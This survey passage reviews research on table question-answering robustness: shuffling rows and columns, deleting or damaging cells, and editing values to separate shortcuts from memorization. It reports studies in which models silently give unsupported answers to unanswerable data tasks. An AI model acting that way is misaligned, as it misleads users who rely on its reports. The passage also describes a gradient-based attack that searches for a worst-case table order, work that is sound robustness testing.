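Shuffling the rows made almost no difference to TableFormer, because Yang and colleagues designed it to ignore order. It is based on TAPAS but drops the row and column numbers and restarts the numbering of word positions in each cell. The only remaining label based on a comparison between cells is a value's numerical rank, which depends on the values and not on their positions in the table.

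With nothing else, the network could not tell that Russia and its 2 gold medals belong together. Yang and colleagues put this information into the attention scores, which determine how much each word draws on each other word:

score(i, j) = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + b(i, j)

The first term measures how well the vectors for words i and j match, where d is the length of the vectors. The second is one of 13 learned numbers, chosen by the relation between the two words. For example, one number is for two cells in the same row, another for a cell and its column header, and another for a question word and a cell. "Russia" and its gold count stay in the same row when the rows are reordered, so their score stays the same. When Yang and colleagues removed the same-row number, accuracy on the SQA development set fell from 62.1% to 32.1%.

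On the SQA test set, shuffling rows and columns lowered the scores of four versions of TAPAS by 3.7 to 6.5 points. Their variation percentages ranged from 10.8% to 15.1%, while TableFormer's was at most 0.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute this remaining variation to tables with two identical columns, which force the system to choose one at random.

TableFormer's answers do not depend on the order of rows and columns, but this shows little about whether it understands the question. The best version scored 52.6% on WikiTableQuestions, so it answered nearly half the questions wrong, and it would do so in any order. A shortcut such as "take the nation with the largest Total" also ignores the order of rows and columns.

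ROBUT's results support this. TableFormer lost 5.9 points when synonyms replaced the headers, about as many as TAPAS with 6.2, and it did no better than TAPAS when annotators reworded the questions. Removing the row numbers prevented TableFormer from using rules about position, but it still depended on matching words. Without row numbers, it also couldn't answer some legitimate questions, such as which entry is at the top.

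### Moving the answer row and turning the table

Failures are hard to diagnose when a test mixes question types, because a system may miss the right cell or find it and then calculate badly. Zhou and colleagues designed FREB-TQA to separate these two errors. They sorted questions from WikiTableQuestions, WikiSQL, SQA and TAT-QA into extraction questions, whose answer is in a single cell, and reasoning questions, which need a count, a comparison or arithmetic. The benchmark tests systems on extraction questions by changing the table's structure, and on reasoning questions by moving or removing the relevant cells or editing their values. It contains 75,205 altered examples made from 8,590 questions.

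For the structure tests, Zhou and colleagues shuffled everything, as Zhao and colleagues had done. In a separate test, they moved only the row with the answer, to a random place in the top, middle or bottom third of the table. They also transposed the tables, turning rows into columns. The next table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the four datasets. Binder is a system in which GPT-3.5 writes a query and a program runs it.

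| System | All rows shuffled | Answer row to top | Answer row to middle | Answer row to bottom | All columns shuffled | Transposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX | −2.0 | −0.4 | −2.0 | −2.6 | −3.4 | −55.4 |
| OmniTab | −1.3 | +0.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 | −1.7 | −57.8 |
| TAPAS | −1.9 | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.7 | −61.0 |
| Binder | −1.9 | −2.7 | −3.1 | −3.5 | −3.8 | −51.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | −1.1 | −1.8 | −2.8 | −2.6 | −5.1 | −17.3 |
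| Llama 2 | −2.6 | −0.7 | −2.6 | −3.4 | −5.4 | −30.6 |

Every system did worse when the answer row was near the bottom of the table than when it was near the top, so there is a positional bias. The difference was only 0.8 to 2.7 points, so Zhou and colleagues' claim that row position has a high impact seems too strong. On WikiSQL, the accuracy of TAPEX, OmniTab and TAPAS hardly changed wherever the row was placed.

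Many more results changed than the averages show. On WikiTableQuestions, shuffling the rows lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by only 0.6 points, but its variation percentage, the share of questions whose answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, was 11.3%. About 6% of answers went from right to wrong, and more than 5% went from wrong to right. Because the split is so even, much of the variation may come from the model's own randomness rather than the shuffle.

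TAPEX lost 3.1 points to row shuffling on the WikiTableQuestions part of FREB-TQA, far less than the 11.2 points it lost in ROBUT. The main reason is probably that ROBUT includes questions that need several rows, where a shuffle changes more than the location of one cell. ROBUT may also have kept questions about relative position, such as which row comes next. Table length probably explains little of the gap. FREB-TQA used only tables short enough for every system to read in full, whereas a system that cuts off long tables could lose the answer when a shuffle moves it to the end. But TableFormer, which presumably cuts off tables just as TAPAS does, kept 97% of its right answers in ROBUT.

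Transposing the table did far more damage. OmniTab lost 57.8 of its 82.2 points, and TAPAS fell from 92.6% to 4.5% on WikiSQL. The first row of the transposed medal table is "Nation, Russia, France, Hungary, Ukraine, Bulgaria, Poland", and a system that reads headers from the first row will treat these as column names. Binder then has to write a query for a table with columns called Russia and France but none called Gold.

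People can read a table in either direction, so the losses on transposed tables show a real limit on what these systems learned. They are weak evidence of a shortcut in the dataset, however, because nearly all the training tables have headers at the top and a reader has to assume some convention. GPT-3.5 lost 17.3 points, much less than the others, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that it had seen a greater variety of tables in training. Fine-tuning TAPEX, OmniTab and TAPAS on transposed tables recovered only part of their losses.

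### Stable answers can be wrong

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models*, reduced the task to little more than finding a place in a table. Their benchmark, StructQA, has 7,500 questions on 500 tables from WikiTableQuestions, such as which value is in a given row and column. They shuffled the rows and columns and measured accuracy and consistency (the share of answers that stayed the same).

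The paper that introduced the benchmark also introduced TAMO, which gives a language model each table twice, as text and as a summary from a separate encoder. The encoder treats each row and each column as an unordered set of cells. Both versions of Llama 2 listed in the table were fully fine-tuned on StructQA.

| System | Original accuracy | Accuracy after shuffling | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
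| TAPAS | 4.7% | 4.7% | 65.5% |
| TAPEX | 12.3% | 9.6% | 54.7% |
| Llama 2, text only | 62.0% | 42.9% | 51.5% |
| Llama 2 with TAMO | 69.4% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

TAPAS was the most consistent of the four but got almost everything wrong. Li and colleagues point out that it is easier for a model to stay consistent when it is consistently incorrect, so consistency means little without accuracy.

The questions also cause a problem, because four of the five kinds give a row number or ask which rows contain a value. "What is the value in the column Gold of sample row 1?" has the answer 2 in the original medal table and 0 if Poland's row moves to the top. The old answer remains correct only if each row carries a number that moves with it. Without such numbers, a system that reads the table properly should change its answer, and the consistency score would penalize it. Locating a row by its number is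 hard for language models even when the rows haven't been shuffled. GPT-4.1 scored 60.3% and DeepSeek-R1 57.5% on the original tables.

Zeng and colleagues repeated the shuffles in November 2026 with RoTA, a refinement of TAMO that gives the model separate summaries of cells, rows and columns. They shuffled only the text and left the encoder's summaries unchanged. Accuracy fell from 65.4% to 60.1% when they reordered the rows, 60.3% when they reordered the columns and 57.3% when they reordered both. The model evidently still depends on the order of the text even when it also receives an order-free summary. TableFormer avoids this only because it has no ordered copy of the table.

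In the same experiment, TAMO scored 53.3% after both shuffles. Li and colleagues had reported 43.5% for a comparable version, although the two versions scored within a point of each other on the original tables. The ten-point gap is unexplained, but it suggests that details of the shuffling procedure can matter as much as the differences between systems.

### Searching for the worst order

Randomly shuffling a table shows how an arbitrary order affects a model. Dong and colleagues also wanted to know how much damage the worst order does, so in May 2026 they presented Adversarial Table Permutation (ATP), an attack designed to find that order.

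Trying every order is impractical because a table with n rows below the header and m columns has n! × m! arrangements. The small medal table has 518,400, an 8 by 8 table has about 1.6 billion, and a 9 by 9 table has about 130 billion. ATP instead uses the model's gradients, which makes it a white-box attack.

Gradients need gradual changes, and there is nothing halfway between two orders of rows. SAGE had the same problem with the choice of words, and ATP solves it in a similar way, with blends. One can write any reordering as a permutation matrix, a grid of zeros with a single 1 in each row and each column. ATP relaxes this to a doubly stochastic matrix, whose entries can be any numbers from 0 to 1 as long as every row and every column adds up to 1. For two nations, one such matrix is

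| | Russia | France |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second place | 0.3 | 0.7 |

It puts a mixture of 70% Russia and 30% France in first place. No real table contains such a row, but the model works with vectors, which can be averaged. Birkhoff and von Neumann proved that the doubly stochastic matrices are exactly the weighted averages of the permutation matrices, so the search space contains every real order, the mixtures of those orders, and nothing else.

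ATP adjusts one matrix for the rows, D_r, and one for the columns, D_c, to make this quantity as large as possible:

L_CE − λ₁H(D_r) − λ₂H(D_c)

L_CE is the sum of −log p over the words of the correct answer, where p is the model's probability for each word. It grows as the correct answer becomes less likely. H is the entropy of a matrix, −Σ D log D, which is zero for a real order and about 1.2 for the mixture above. Subtracting it pushes the search towards real orders, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly. After 20 steps, the attack replaces each matrix with the closest permutation matrix and gives the model an ordinary table, with the header still on top. The attack takes about ten seconds per question on one A100 graphics processor.

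The scores below are for WikiTableQuestions. Gemini 2.5 compared each answer with the reference answer, without seeing the table, and gave it a mark from 0 to 1, so the scores are not accuracies. The evolutionary search tries 30 orders per question and keeps recombining the most harmful ones. It needs no gradients, so it also works on closed models.

| Model | Original order | One random shuffle | Worst of 20 shuffles | Evolutionary search | ATP |
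|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| TableLLM 8B | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 | not possible |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.63 | not possible |

TableLLM was trained specifically on table questions, but this did not make it more robust. Reordering columns lowered scores more than reordering rows. Llama's score fell to 0.35 when ATP could reorder only the rows and to 0.31 when it could reorder only the columns. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because changing the column order changes the text of every row.

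A single random shuffle lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.17 here, 0.04 on FeTaQA and 0.28 on TAT-QA. The TAT-QA drop may partly reflect damage to the tables themselves. Financial tables often group rows under headings such as "Current assets", and a shuffle separates the items from their heading, so even an accountant might not be able to tell two lines called "Other" apart. Reversing the rows, which keeps neighbouring rows together, lowered GPT-4o's score on TAT-QA by only 0.01.

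The example that Dong and colleagues print in full also allows more than one explanation. The question asks which Australian sports competition had the largest average match attendance. On the original table, Llama correctly named the State of Origin series, with 62,202. On the attacked table, it began copying out the rows, with many errors, and stopped at "The maximum value in average Match attendance is 62". It scored 0.1. Dong and colleagues measured less attention to the correct row and conclude that the new order misdirected the model's search for evidence. But the model seems to have been writing the correct number when the answer stopped, so perhaps the attack ruined the answer by making it too long.

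*MMTU* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models, up to GPT-5, on 28,136 questions from 25 kinds of table task. Shuffling a table's rows or columns could still lower their scores, though the table's text format, such as CSV or HTML, affected them less than it affected earlier models. No published shuffling test appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### What the two kinds of drop mean for ordinary use

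The drop in performance after a random shuffle estimates how much worse a model would do if its users' tables came in random order. For most users this is probably an overestimate, because real tables are rarely in random order. People sort their rows and usually put names in the first column, so randomly ordered columns are stranger than almost anything a user would supply. Randomly ordered rows are more realistic, for instance when somebody has sorted a spreadsheet by a column unrelated to the question.

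The worst-case drop instead measures whether any bad order exists. Suppose a model fails on one in every thousand arrangements of the medal table. A user would almost never notice, but about 518 of the 518,400 arrangements would be bad, and a perfect search would find one and count the question as a failure. As with the searches for harmful rewordings, small chances of failure also add up over 20 or 30 tries, and some of those failures may be random errors unrelated to order.

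The worst case matters when whoever controls the layout wants a wrong answer, as a company supplying figures to an automated reader might, or when someone needs a guarantee. ATP doesn't provide a guarantee, because its 20-step search can miss the worst order. The true minimum may therefore be lower than the scores it reports.

### Telling a shortcut from a fragile reading

Neither kind of drop shows why a model failed. Zhou and colleagues came closest to separating two possible reasons, reliance on a positional shortcut and general sensitivity to row order, using the reasoning questions from WikiTableQuestions. Tables are usually sorted, so a rule like "the least is in the last row" can help with questions that compare values but not with most others. General sensitivity to order should affect both groups of questions. Zhou and colleagues moved the relevant rows and compared the variation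 percentages for the two groups.

| System | Other questions | Comparison questions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 4.04% | 10.98% | 6.94 |
| Llama 2 | 12.89% | 17.11% | 4.22 |
| OmniTab | 6.02% | 7.37% | 1.35 |
| TAPEX | 9.70% | 10.24% | 0.54 |
| Binder | 9.07% | 9.47% | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.40% | 16.62% | 0.22 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that all six systems use shortcuts, since every gap is above zero. But there were at most 1,562 questions, split into two groups, so a gap of a point or less could easily be due to chance. The evidence that TAPAS uses shortcuts is good, and it fits the system's tendency to choose song lengths near the end of the table. The evidence for Llama 2 is fair. For the other four, nearly all the variation seems to come from sensitivity to order or from noise. Even the large gaps may arise because comparisons are harder and their answers less stable.

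Reversing the rows moves the first row to the end, so a model that relied on the first row should do much worse. On WikiTableQuestions, reversal lowered GPT-4o's score only from 0.95 to 0.91 and Llama 3.1's from 0.46 to 0.41, much less than a random shuffle of rows and columns did. This counts against a simple first-row rule as the main cause of their failures, though the models may still use one on some questions. Only about a quarter of the questions in WikiTableQuestions need a superlative, and if GPT-4o's whole loss fell on those, it would amount to about one in six of them.

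One random shuffle lowered Llama 3.1's score by 0.15, but choosing the worst of 20 shuffles lowered it by only another 0.02. If the failures had been scattered among the possible orders, trying 20 shuffles should have revealed far more of them. Taken at face value, the scores mean that the model answered many questions wrongly in almost any order except the original. The original order might help because it is sorted, which would make a shortcut possible, or because the model had seen these Wikipedia tables in training and remembered them in that order.

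A more selective shuffle could separate some of these possibilities. Keeping Russia's row at the top of the medal table and shuffling the other five gives 120 orders. A model that follows the first-row rule will answer "Russia" every time, while a model that compares the numbers but reads unfamiliar layouts badly will make some mistakes. When the test is repeated with Poland's row on top, the first-row model will always answer "Poland", and the other model should do about as well as before. A model that has memorized the result will pass both tests.

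## Removing or damaging the evidence

Unlike shuffling, deleting the Gold column from the medal table removes the figures needed to answer "Which nation earned the most gold medals?" A system that works by reading the table should then fail or reply that it cannot tell. One that still answers "Russia" may have learned the result in training, guessed, or used a remaining clue, such as Russia's place in the top row.

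Sometimes the remaining data is enough to answer the question. Subtracting silver and bronze from each total gives Russia 2 golds, France and Hungary 1 each, and the others none, so a careful reader could rebuild the deleted gold column. A correct answer after the deletion suggests a shortcut only if nobody could work it out from what remains. Deleting the whole table guarantees that, but the test then can't detect shortcuts that depend on the table's layout.

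### What survives without the table

Zhou and colleagues ran both versions of the test in FREB-TQA, on questions that need a count, a comparison or arithmetic. In one version they replaced the table with a single cell containing the word "None". In the other they removed only the cells needed for the answer, which a language model had marked for WikiTableQuestions.

| System | Full table | Relevant cells removed | No table | Share of score left with no table |
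|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX | 52.26% | 9.57% | 8.84% | 17% |
| OmniTab | 58.12% | 12.55% | 7.76% | 13% |
| TAPAS | 47.02% | 8.21% | 2.80% | 6% |
| Binder | 45.67% | 11.62% | 6.86% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.06% | 16.52% | 6.95% | 17% |
| Llama 2 | 35.92% | 11.91% | 7.44% | 21% |

Every system lost at least 79% of its score without the table, so memory and blind guessing cannot account for most of the right answers. The systems kept between 6% and 21% of their scores, which is a rough upper limit on the share of the original right answers that needed no table. The true share may be lower because a system may have correctly guessed some answers that it got wrong with the table.

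Guessing probably explains a good part of the remainder. One question in WikiTableQuestions, about a table of golf championships, asks whether the United States or Scotland is better. A random guess is right half the time, and someone who follows golf will be right more often. Many other answers are small counts, which can also be guessed.

Zhou and colleagues conclude from TAPAS's low score that it relies the most on the cells, but its design is a simpler explanation. TAPAS answers by selecting cells and sometimes applying an operation to them, so when the only cell contains "None", it cannot answer "Russia" even if its network has stored that answer. TAPEX and GPT-3.5 can generate any text as an answer.

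A low score without the table also doesn't rule out the positional shortcuts that TAPAS showed when Zhou and colleagues moved the table's rows, because a model can't use a rule such as "the least is in the last row" without a table.

GPT-3.5 scored nearly 10 points higher with only the supposedly irrelevant cells than with no table. A language model had marked the relevant cells, and it may have missed some. The remaining cells may also have allowed sound inferences. About 70% of the marked cells contained text, not numbers, and if the titles are removed from a list of albums, a reader can still count the rows by their dates. On TAT-QA, where the dataset's annotations identify the relevant cells and all of them are numbers, GPT-3.5 fell from 36.17% to 1.73% when those cells were removed, and to zero without a table. Financial calculations are also hard to guess, which helps explain the difference.

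### The answer "2019"

TAPEX and OmniTab behaved differently on TAT-QA. They were poor at it to begin with, but they kept much of what they had. The percentages correspond to these numbers of right answers out of 539:

| System | Full table | Relevant cells removed | No table |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX | 52 | 29 | 19 |
| OmniTab | 54 | 33 | 21 |

Zhou and colleagues found that every question the two systems still got right had the answer "2019". They attribute this to an uneven distribution of answers in the benchmark, which the systems had learned during fine-tuning. Company reports usually compare two or three years, so the latest year is probably a good guess when a question asks which year had the highest value.

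If the finding covers all 33 answers that OmniTab still got right without the table, a program that always printed "2019" would score at least 6.1% on these questions, compared with OmniTab's 10.0% with the full table. This is one of the clearest dataset shortcuts found in table question answering, though it involves only two systems, both of which did poorly on the benchmark. GPT-3.5 and Binder, which were not fine-tuned in this way, got nothing right without the table.

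### Choosing between two statements

The guessing rate in those tests is unknown. In *Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables*, Pang, Cao and colleagues (2024) fixed the rate at 50% by giving models one true and one false statement about a table. The true statements came from ToTTo, a dataset built on Wikipedia tables, and HiTab, which uses statistical reports. The researchers then withheld the tables for 500 questions.

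| Model | ToTTo, with table | ToTTo, without | HiTab, with table | HiTab, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.6% | 52.2% | 47.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 63.3% | 56.0% | 53.4% | 46.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70.0% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 48.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.1% | 56.8% | 68.3% | 52.4% |

Pang and colleagues describe the scores without tables as nearly random and conclude that the benchmark measures real skill with tables. That is fair for HiTab, but on ToTTo, GPT-3.5 scored 25.1 points above chance with the table and 6.8 without it. It therefore kept 27% of its advantage over guessing, as did Llama 2 70B.

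With the tables removed, the models kept more of their accuracy on Wikipedia tables than on statistical reports, as we would expect if they were relying on memory. The wording of the options could also have helped, because language models wrote most of the false statements, but that clue was available in both datasets. The figures are too rough to settle whether memory explains the difference. Sampling error is about four points either way on 500 questions, the scores with tables come from the full test set, and the GPT-3.5 row seems to mix two versions of the model.

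### Testing whether a model knows a table

Contamination is the presence of benchmark tables, questions or answers in a model's training data. The obvious check is to prompt the model to reproduce part of the table. This misses contamination when the model cannot reproduce a row but has retained enough information about it to choose the right answer.

*When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions with five options to test whether a model recognizes a dataset. In a completion question, the model gets a real row with about a fifth of its columns hidden and picks the missing values. In an existence question, it gets five full rows and picks the one that is in the dataset. There are 200 questions of each type, mostly about unusual rows, which are harder to guess from general statistics.

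A model can do well on such questions without having seen the table. Given five versions of Russia's row, it could pick the one in which the medals add up to the total. So Silvestri and colleagues repeated the questions on altered copies of each dataset. One copy resamples every column separately, which keeps the common values but destroys the real rows. Another swaps values within each column, and a third replaces the column names and categories with codes. The medal counts would still add up in the coded copy, so a model that relied on the sums should do equally well there, and one that had memorized the original should do worse.

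Silvestri and colleagues compared each model with random guessing and with two simple statistical guessers, using McNemar's test, which ignores questions that both got right or both got wrong. If the model alone was right on 60 questions and the guesser alone on 30, chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in a thousand. They call a model contaminated if it beats random guessing on the original data at the 1% significance level.

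By that rule, the test found prior knowledge of Adult (census records) and Titanic (passengers) in all six models in the published register. It found prior knowledge of a dataset of credit-card defaults in five models and of Iris (flower measurements) in four. It found none for the other four public datasets, or for an invented one that no model could have seen. An older test that asks for exact rows had found none for Adult in 250 attempts per model.

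The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. Mistral 7B correctly reproduced 52 of 250 rows of Iris, but the new test did not flag it. Silvestri and colleagues acknowledge that their method can show contamination but cannot rule it out.

Beating random guessing is also weak evidence that a model remembers a dataset. On Titanic, models did fairly well even on the copy with resampled columns, so part of their advantage came from knowing which values are common. They did much worse with exchanged values or coded names. This drop could reflect memory of the dataset, but it could also reflect ordinary knowledge, such as that first-class tickets cost more, which is equally useless once the labels are codes. Silvestri and colleagues treat beating the statistical guessers as stronger evidence, and they report such a result on Titanic.

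None of the datasets is a question-answering benchmark, and the method does not measure how much contamination raises a score, so the register does not support conclusions about WikiTableQuestions. Language models have probably seen that benchmark's Wikipedia tables, but it does not follow that this helps them much.

### Shortcut or memory?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to separate the two explanations in their word-deletion study, which tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another. If a model stays accurate without any nouns because it memorized the text, its accuracy should drop least on items whose text was in its training data. They checked this using the public training data of a related model. Only 7 of the 80 comparisons between seen and unseen items showed a clear difference, and those went in both directions.

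If models rely on shortcuts, deleting the words that predict the label should hurt their accuracy more than deleting other words. Crowdworkers who wrote false statements for the MNLI benchmark often used words like "not" and "never", so a model can guess many labels from the second sentence alone. For the three models that performed best on MNLI, deleting nouns reduced accuracy less on items that a simple word-based classifier could solve this way, while deleting words like "not" reduced it more.

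The best evidence came from new items that no tested model could have memorised. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two language models write statements about them, some in MNLI's style and some without its usual cues. Volunteers checked the labels. When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style items, compared with 37% to 57% on the items without the cues. This is good evidence that the models use shortcuts, at least on this benchmark. Most items had only one volunteer's label, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

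With every word in place, the same models scored between 93% and 98% on the items without cues. They could evidently do the task properly, but the benchmark didn't require them to. A correct answer to a corrupted item therefore shows that the item can be answered without understanding, but it doesn't show that the model lacks understanding.

Deleting a table is more like another of their experiments, which removed the evidence passages from yes-or-no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, but kept the questions. The models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. The questions contained no detectable cues and there was no sign of memorised items, so the models most likely relied on general biomedical knowledge, which would also let a person do well without the passages.

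The removal tests on tables probably include all of these cases. "2019" is a shortcut, and some of the ToTTo answers may come from world knowledge or memory of Wikipedia. The WikiTableQuestions answers that stayed correct after the removal could be any mixture of these cases, because none of the tests used tables written after the models were trained.

### Questions that have become unanswerable

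Exact-match scoring also gives zero to both a system that replies "the table doesn't show this" and a system that invents a nation, so the removal scores don't show a difference that matters to users.

In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored the refusals themselves. They took answerable questions about spreadsheets and data files and damaged the files until there was no valid way to reach the answer. Five kinds of damage delete something, such as a column, the needed values or a whole file. Two create a conflict, either between values for the same fact or between columns with the same header but different meanings. Language models made the edits, and experts kept those that received at least 90% of votes as valid, which left 1,205 unanswerable tasks.

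Eight models worked on the tasks with Python and a command line. Another model then judged their replies. A full refusal had to give the right reason and no answer, while a partial refusal recognised the problem but offered a speculative answer anyway. These are the combined results for the six best-known models:

| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal | No valid refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.8% | 15.0% | 68.2% |
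| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.6% | 6.6% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.7% | 9.5% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3% | 7.6% | 84.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.2% | 7.8% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 4.5% | 90.9% |

GPT-5.5 did best of the eight, averaging 24.21% with a partial refusal counted as half. Shi and colleagues examined the failures in one of the two collections and found that 74.8% were silent, meaning that the model gave an unsupported answer without indicating any problem.

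Models almost never noticed conflicts, averaging 0.46% on them and 16.49% on deletions. Suppose the medal table had a second row for Russia, with no golds and a total of 4. The leader would then be either Russia, or France and Hungary together, and the table doesn't show which. A program that sorts by Gold would still run without an error and print "Russia", whereas a missing Gold column would cause an error. Shi and colleagues describe a similar general tendency for models to carry on once they find a calculation that runs, without checking that the data support it.

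The scoring is strict, since a refusal for a sensible but different reason may earn nothing. Some analysts would reasonably pick one of two conflicting values and say so, which would count as a partial refusal, but the models rarely did even that. Warning them about possible damage raised the scores significantly, though they stayed low.

Models that refused well did not necessarily read tables well. Shi and colleagues also made harmless changes to answerable tasks, and GPT-5.5 then failed on 13.2% of the tasks it had previously solved, compared with 9.1% for Claude Sonnet 5. Reordering rows or columns caused comparatively few failures. The most failures came from adding rows explicitly labelled as not being observations, which the models included in their calculations. As in the earlier tests, some of these failures may be random.

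### Damage that a reader can repair

Sometimes the correct answer can still be recovered from a table with errors. If the Gold column of the medal table is shifted down by one row, as might happen in a bad copy from a PDF, Russia's cell is blank and France appears to have 2 golds, so a literal reading gives France as the answer. But France's total is 1, and Russia's total is 2 more than its silver and bronze medals combined, so a careful reader would notice the shift and still answer Russia.

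Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, built 506 test cases from WikiTableQuestions, each with one kind of damage that leaves the original answer correct. They started with 3,891 damaged versions. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected those that had lost their meaning or whose damage did not affect how to find the answer, and five people checked the remaining 640.

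In tests from May 2026, GPT-5.4, given the table as text and a Python sandbox, scored 84.0% on the undamaged tables and 65.0% on the damaged ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 87.6% to 78.9%. Dutta and colleagues did not record whether a model detected the damage, but they repeated the test with a warning that tables might be distorted. GPT-5.4 rose to 74.1% and Opus 4.6 to 84.5%, recovering about half and two thirds of their respective losses. The models could repair much of the damage once warned, so a large part of the problem was that they hadn't checked for it.

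| Type of damage | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, warned | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column shifted up or down | 36.1% | 36.1% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| Cells, rows or columns merged | 56.8% | 65.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Look-alike characters, such as S for 5 | 64.4% | 79.2% | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Decimal and thousands marks swapped | 74.3% | 85.7% | 90.0% | 91.4% |
| Row shifted sideways | 73.2% | 91.1% | 100% | 100% |

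A row shifted sideways is easy to notice because it puts a name under "Gold", but a column shifted down still contains plausible numbers, so the error can be detected only by comparing it with other columns. Opus 4.6 did better on shifted columns, scoring 70.5%, when it got the warning and had to open the file itself instead of reading it in the prompt, though there were only 61 such cases.

Opus 4.6 may have had a small advantage, because its predecessor chose which distortions were recoverable. The published results also don't show how the warning affected answers on undamaged tables, where it might lead a model to "repair" correct data.

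These failures are weak evidence about whether models use shortcuts. A model that answers "France" on the shifted table has compared the numbers in the Gold column, as the question requires, but relied on them too heavily. A model that has memorized the results of the Games would answer "Russia" and pass. Because the test always counts the original answer as correct, it cannot distinguish a model that corrects the damaged table from one that recalls the answer.

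### Looking for the faulty rows

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, directly measured whether models detect errors in tables. The tables contained missing or impossible values, outliers, inconsistent formats and logical contradictions. Human reviewers identified each row whose error could affect the answer, and the models had to list those rows. A trial counted as a success only if the model listed every one.

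One experiment tested whether position mattered by moving the faulty rows as a block from the front of the table to the back, without changing any values. The results cover 60 questions, each with three arrangements of the other rows.

| Model | Reading only, errors at front | Reading only, errors at back | With Python, errors at front | With Python, errors at back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% | 66.1% | 73.3% |
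| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% | 68.9% | 72.2% |

Spreading the faulty rows out made them harder to find. For Qwen Plus without Python, the rate of complete detection fell from 72.3% when the rows were close together to 56.1% when they were far apart. Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect on 41 WikiSQL tables from which they had deleted three needed values. Qwen-Turbo's rate on these tables fell from 80.5% to 48.0%.

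These rates are much higher than the refusal rates in TrustDABench, but the models had been told to look for errors, and the tables and models were different. The measure also ignores false alarms, so a model that listed every row would score 100%. After five inspections, Qwen Plus had reported at least one faulty row in 8 of 13 tables that contained no relevant error. Shuffling the table before each inspection raised its complete detection rate from 58.9% to 78.7%, but also raised the number of these 13 tables with false alarms to 10.

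Handling errors was harder for the models than finding them. On 154 questions, Zhang and colleagues gave the models either a table with every relevant error marked or a table that people had repaired. The marks came with instructions to correct a value where the table supported a correction and otherwise to leave out the row. When the models used Python, accuracy was 39.0 to 59.1 points higher on the repaired tables, while marking the errors made little clear difference compared with the original table. The marks may have caused some of the difficulty, because wrapping a number in an error label turns it into text that a program can't add up. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the models could write code to remove the labels.

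## Changing values so that the table contradicts memory

A model that has memorized the results of the Games passes every test in which the correct answer stays "Russia", so only an edit that changes the correct answer can reveal the memorization.

Suppose an experimenter raises both France's gold count and its total in the medal table from 1 to 3. France now has the most gold medals, but Russia still has the first row and the largest total, so a system that answers "Russia" could be using either of those shortcuts or its memory.

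Swapping the names "Russia" and "France" while leaving every number in place isolates the effect of memory. France then has the first row, the top rank, the most golds and the largest total. Any system that relies on the numbers or the row order will therefore answer "France", so an answer of "Russia" must come from knowledge outside the table.

| Version of the table | Correct answer | First row | Largest Total | Memory |
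|---|---|---|---|---|
| France's Gold and Total raised to 3 | France | Russia | Russia | Russia |
| Names of Russia and France exchanged | France | France | France | Russia |

A system that fails the first version but passes the second is probably using a shortcut within the table, while one that answers "Russia" to both is probably using memory.

### Hand-made edits in FREB-TQA

Zhou and colleagues had three annotators edit the tables for about 2,000 reasoning questions from WikiTableQuestions and TAT-QA. The annotators first cut each table down to the part used in the calculation, to reduce the effect of table length. They then made two altered versions, one that changed the answer and one that kept it. For example, the original answer to "Who received the least amount of votes?" is Olsson, with 4. Raising Olsson's votes to 361 changes the answer to Leslie, who has 15. Raising Leslie's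 votes to 1,500 instead leaves the answer as Olsson.

Two other people answered 200 of the edited questions and agreed with the recorded answers 92.5% and 93.5% of the time. Most of the disagreements came from missing minus signs on percentage changes.

The table gives the results for WikiTableQuestions, with the variation percentage for each kind of edit.

| System | Accuracy before the edit | Variation when the answer changes | Variation when it does not | Difference in points |
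|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX | 48.03% | 30.00% | 5.65% | 24.4 |
| OmniTab | 54.69% | 26.46% | 4.76% | 21.7 |
| TAPAS | 48.57% | 16.39% | 3.81% | 12.6 |
| Binder | 50.88% | 14.56% | 7.96% | 6.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.70% | 23.20% | 8.78% | 14.4 |
| Llama 2 | 33.88% | 32.45% | 6.31% | 26.1 |

The last column is the most informative because it compares two versions with similar edits, only one of which changes the correct answer. Every system did worse when the answer changed, so some of their original correct answers must have come from something other than the correct computation, or from a computation that worked only for familiar values.

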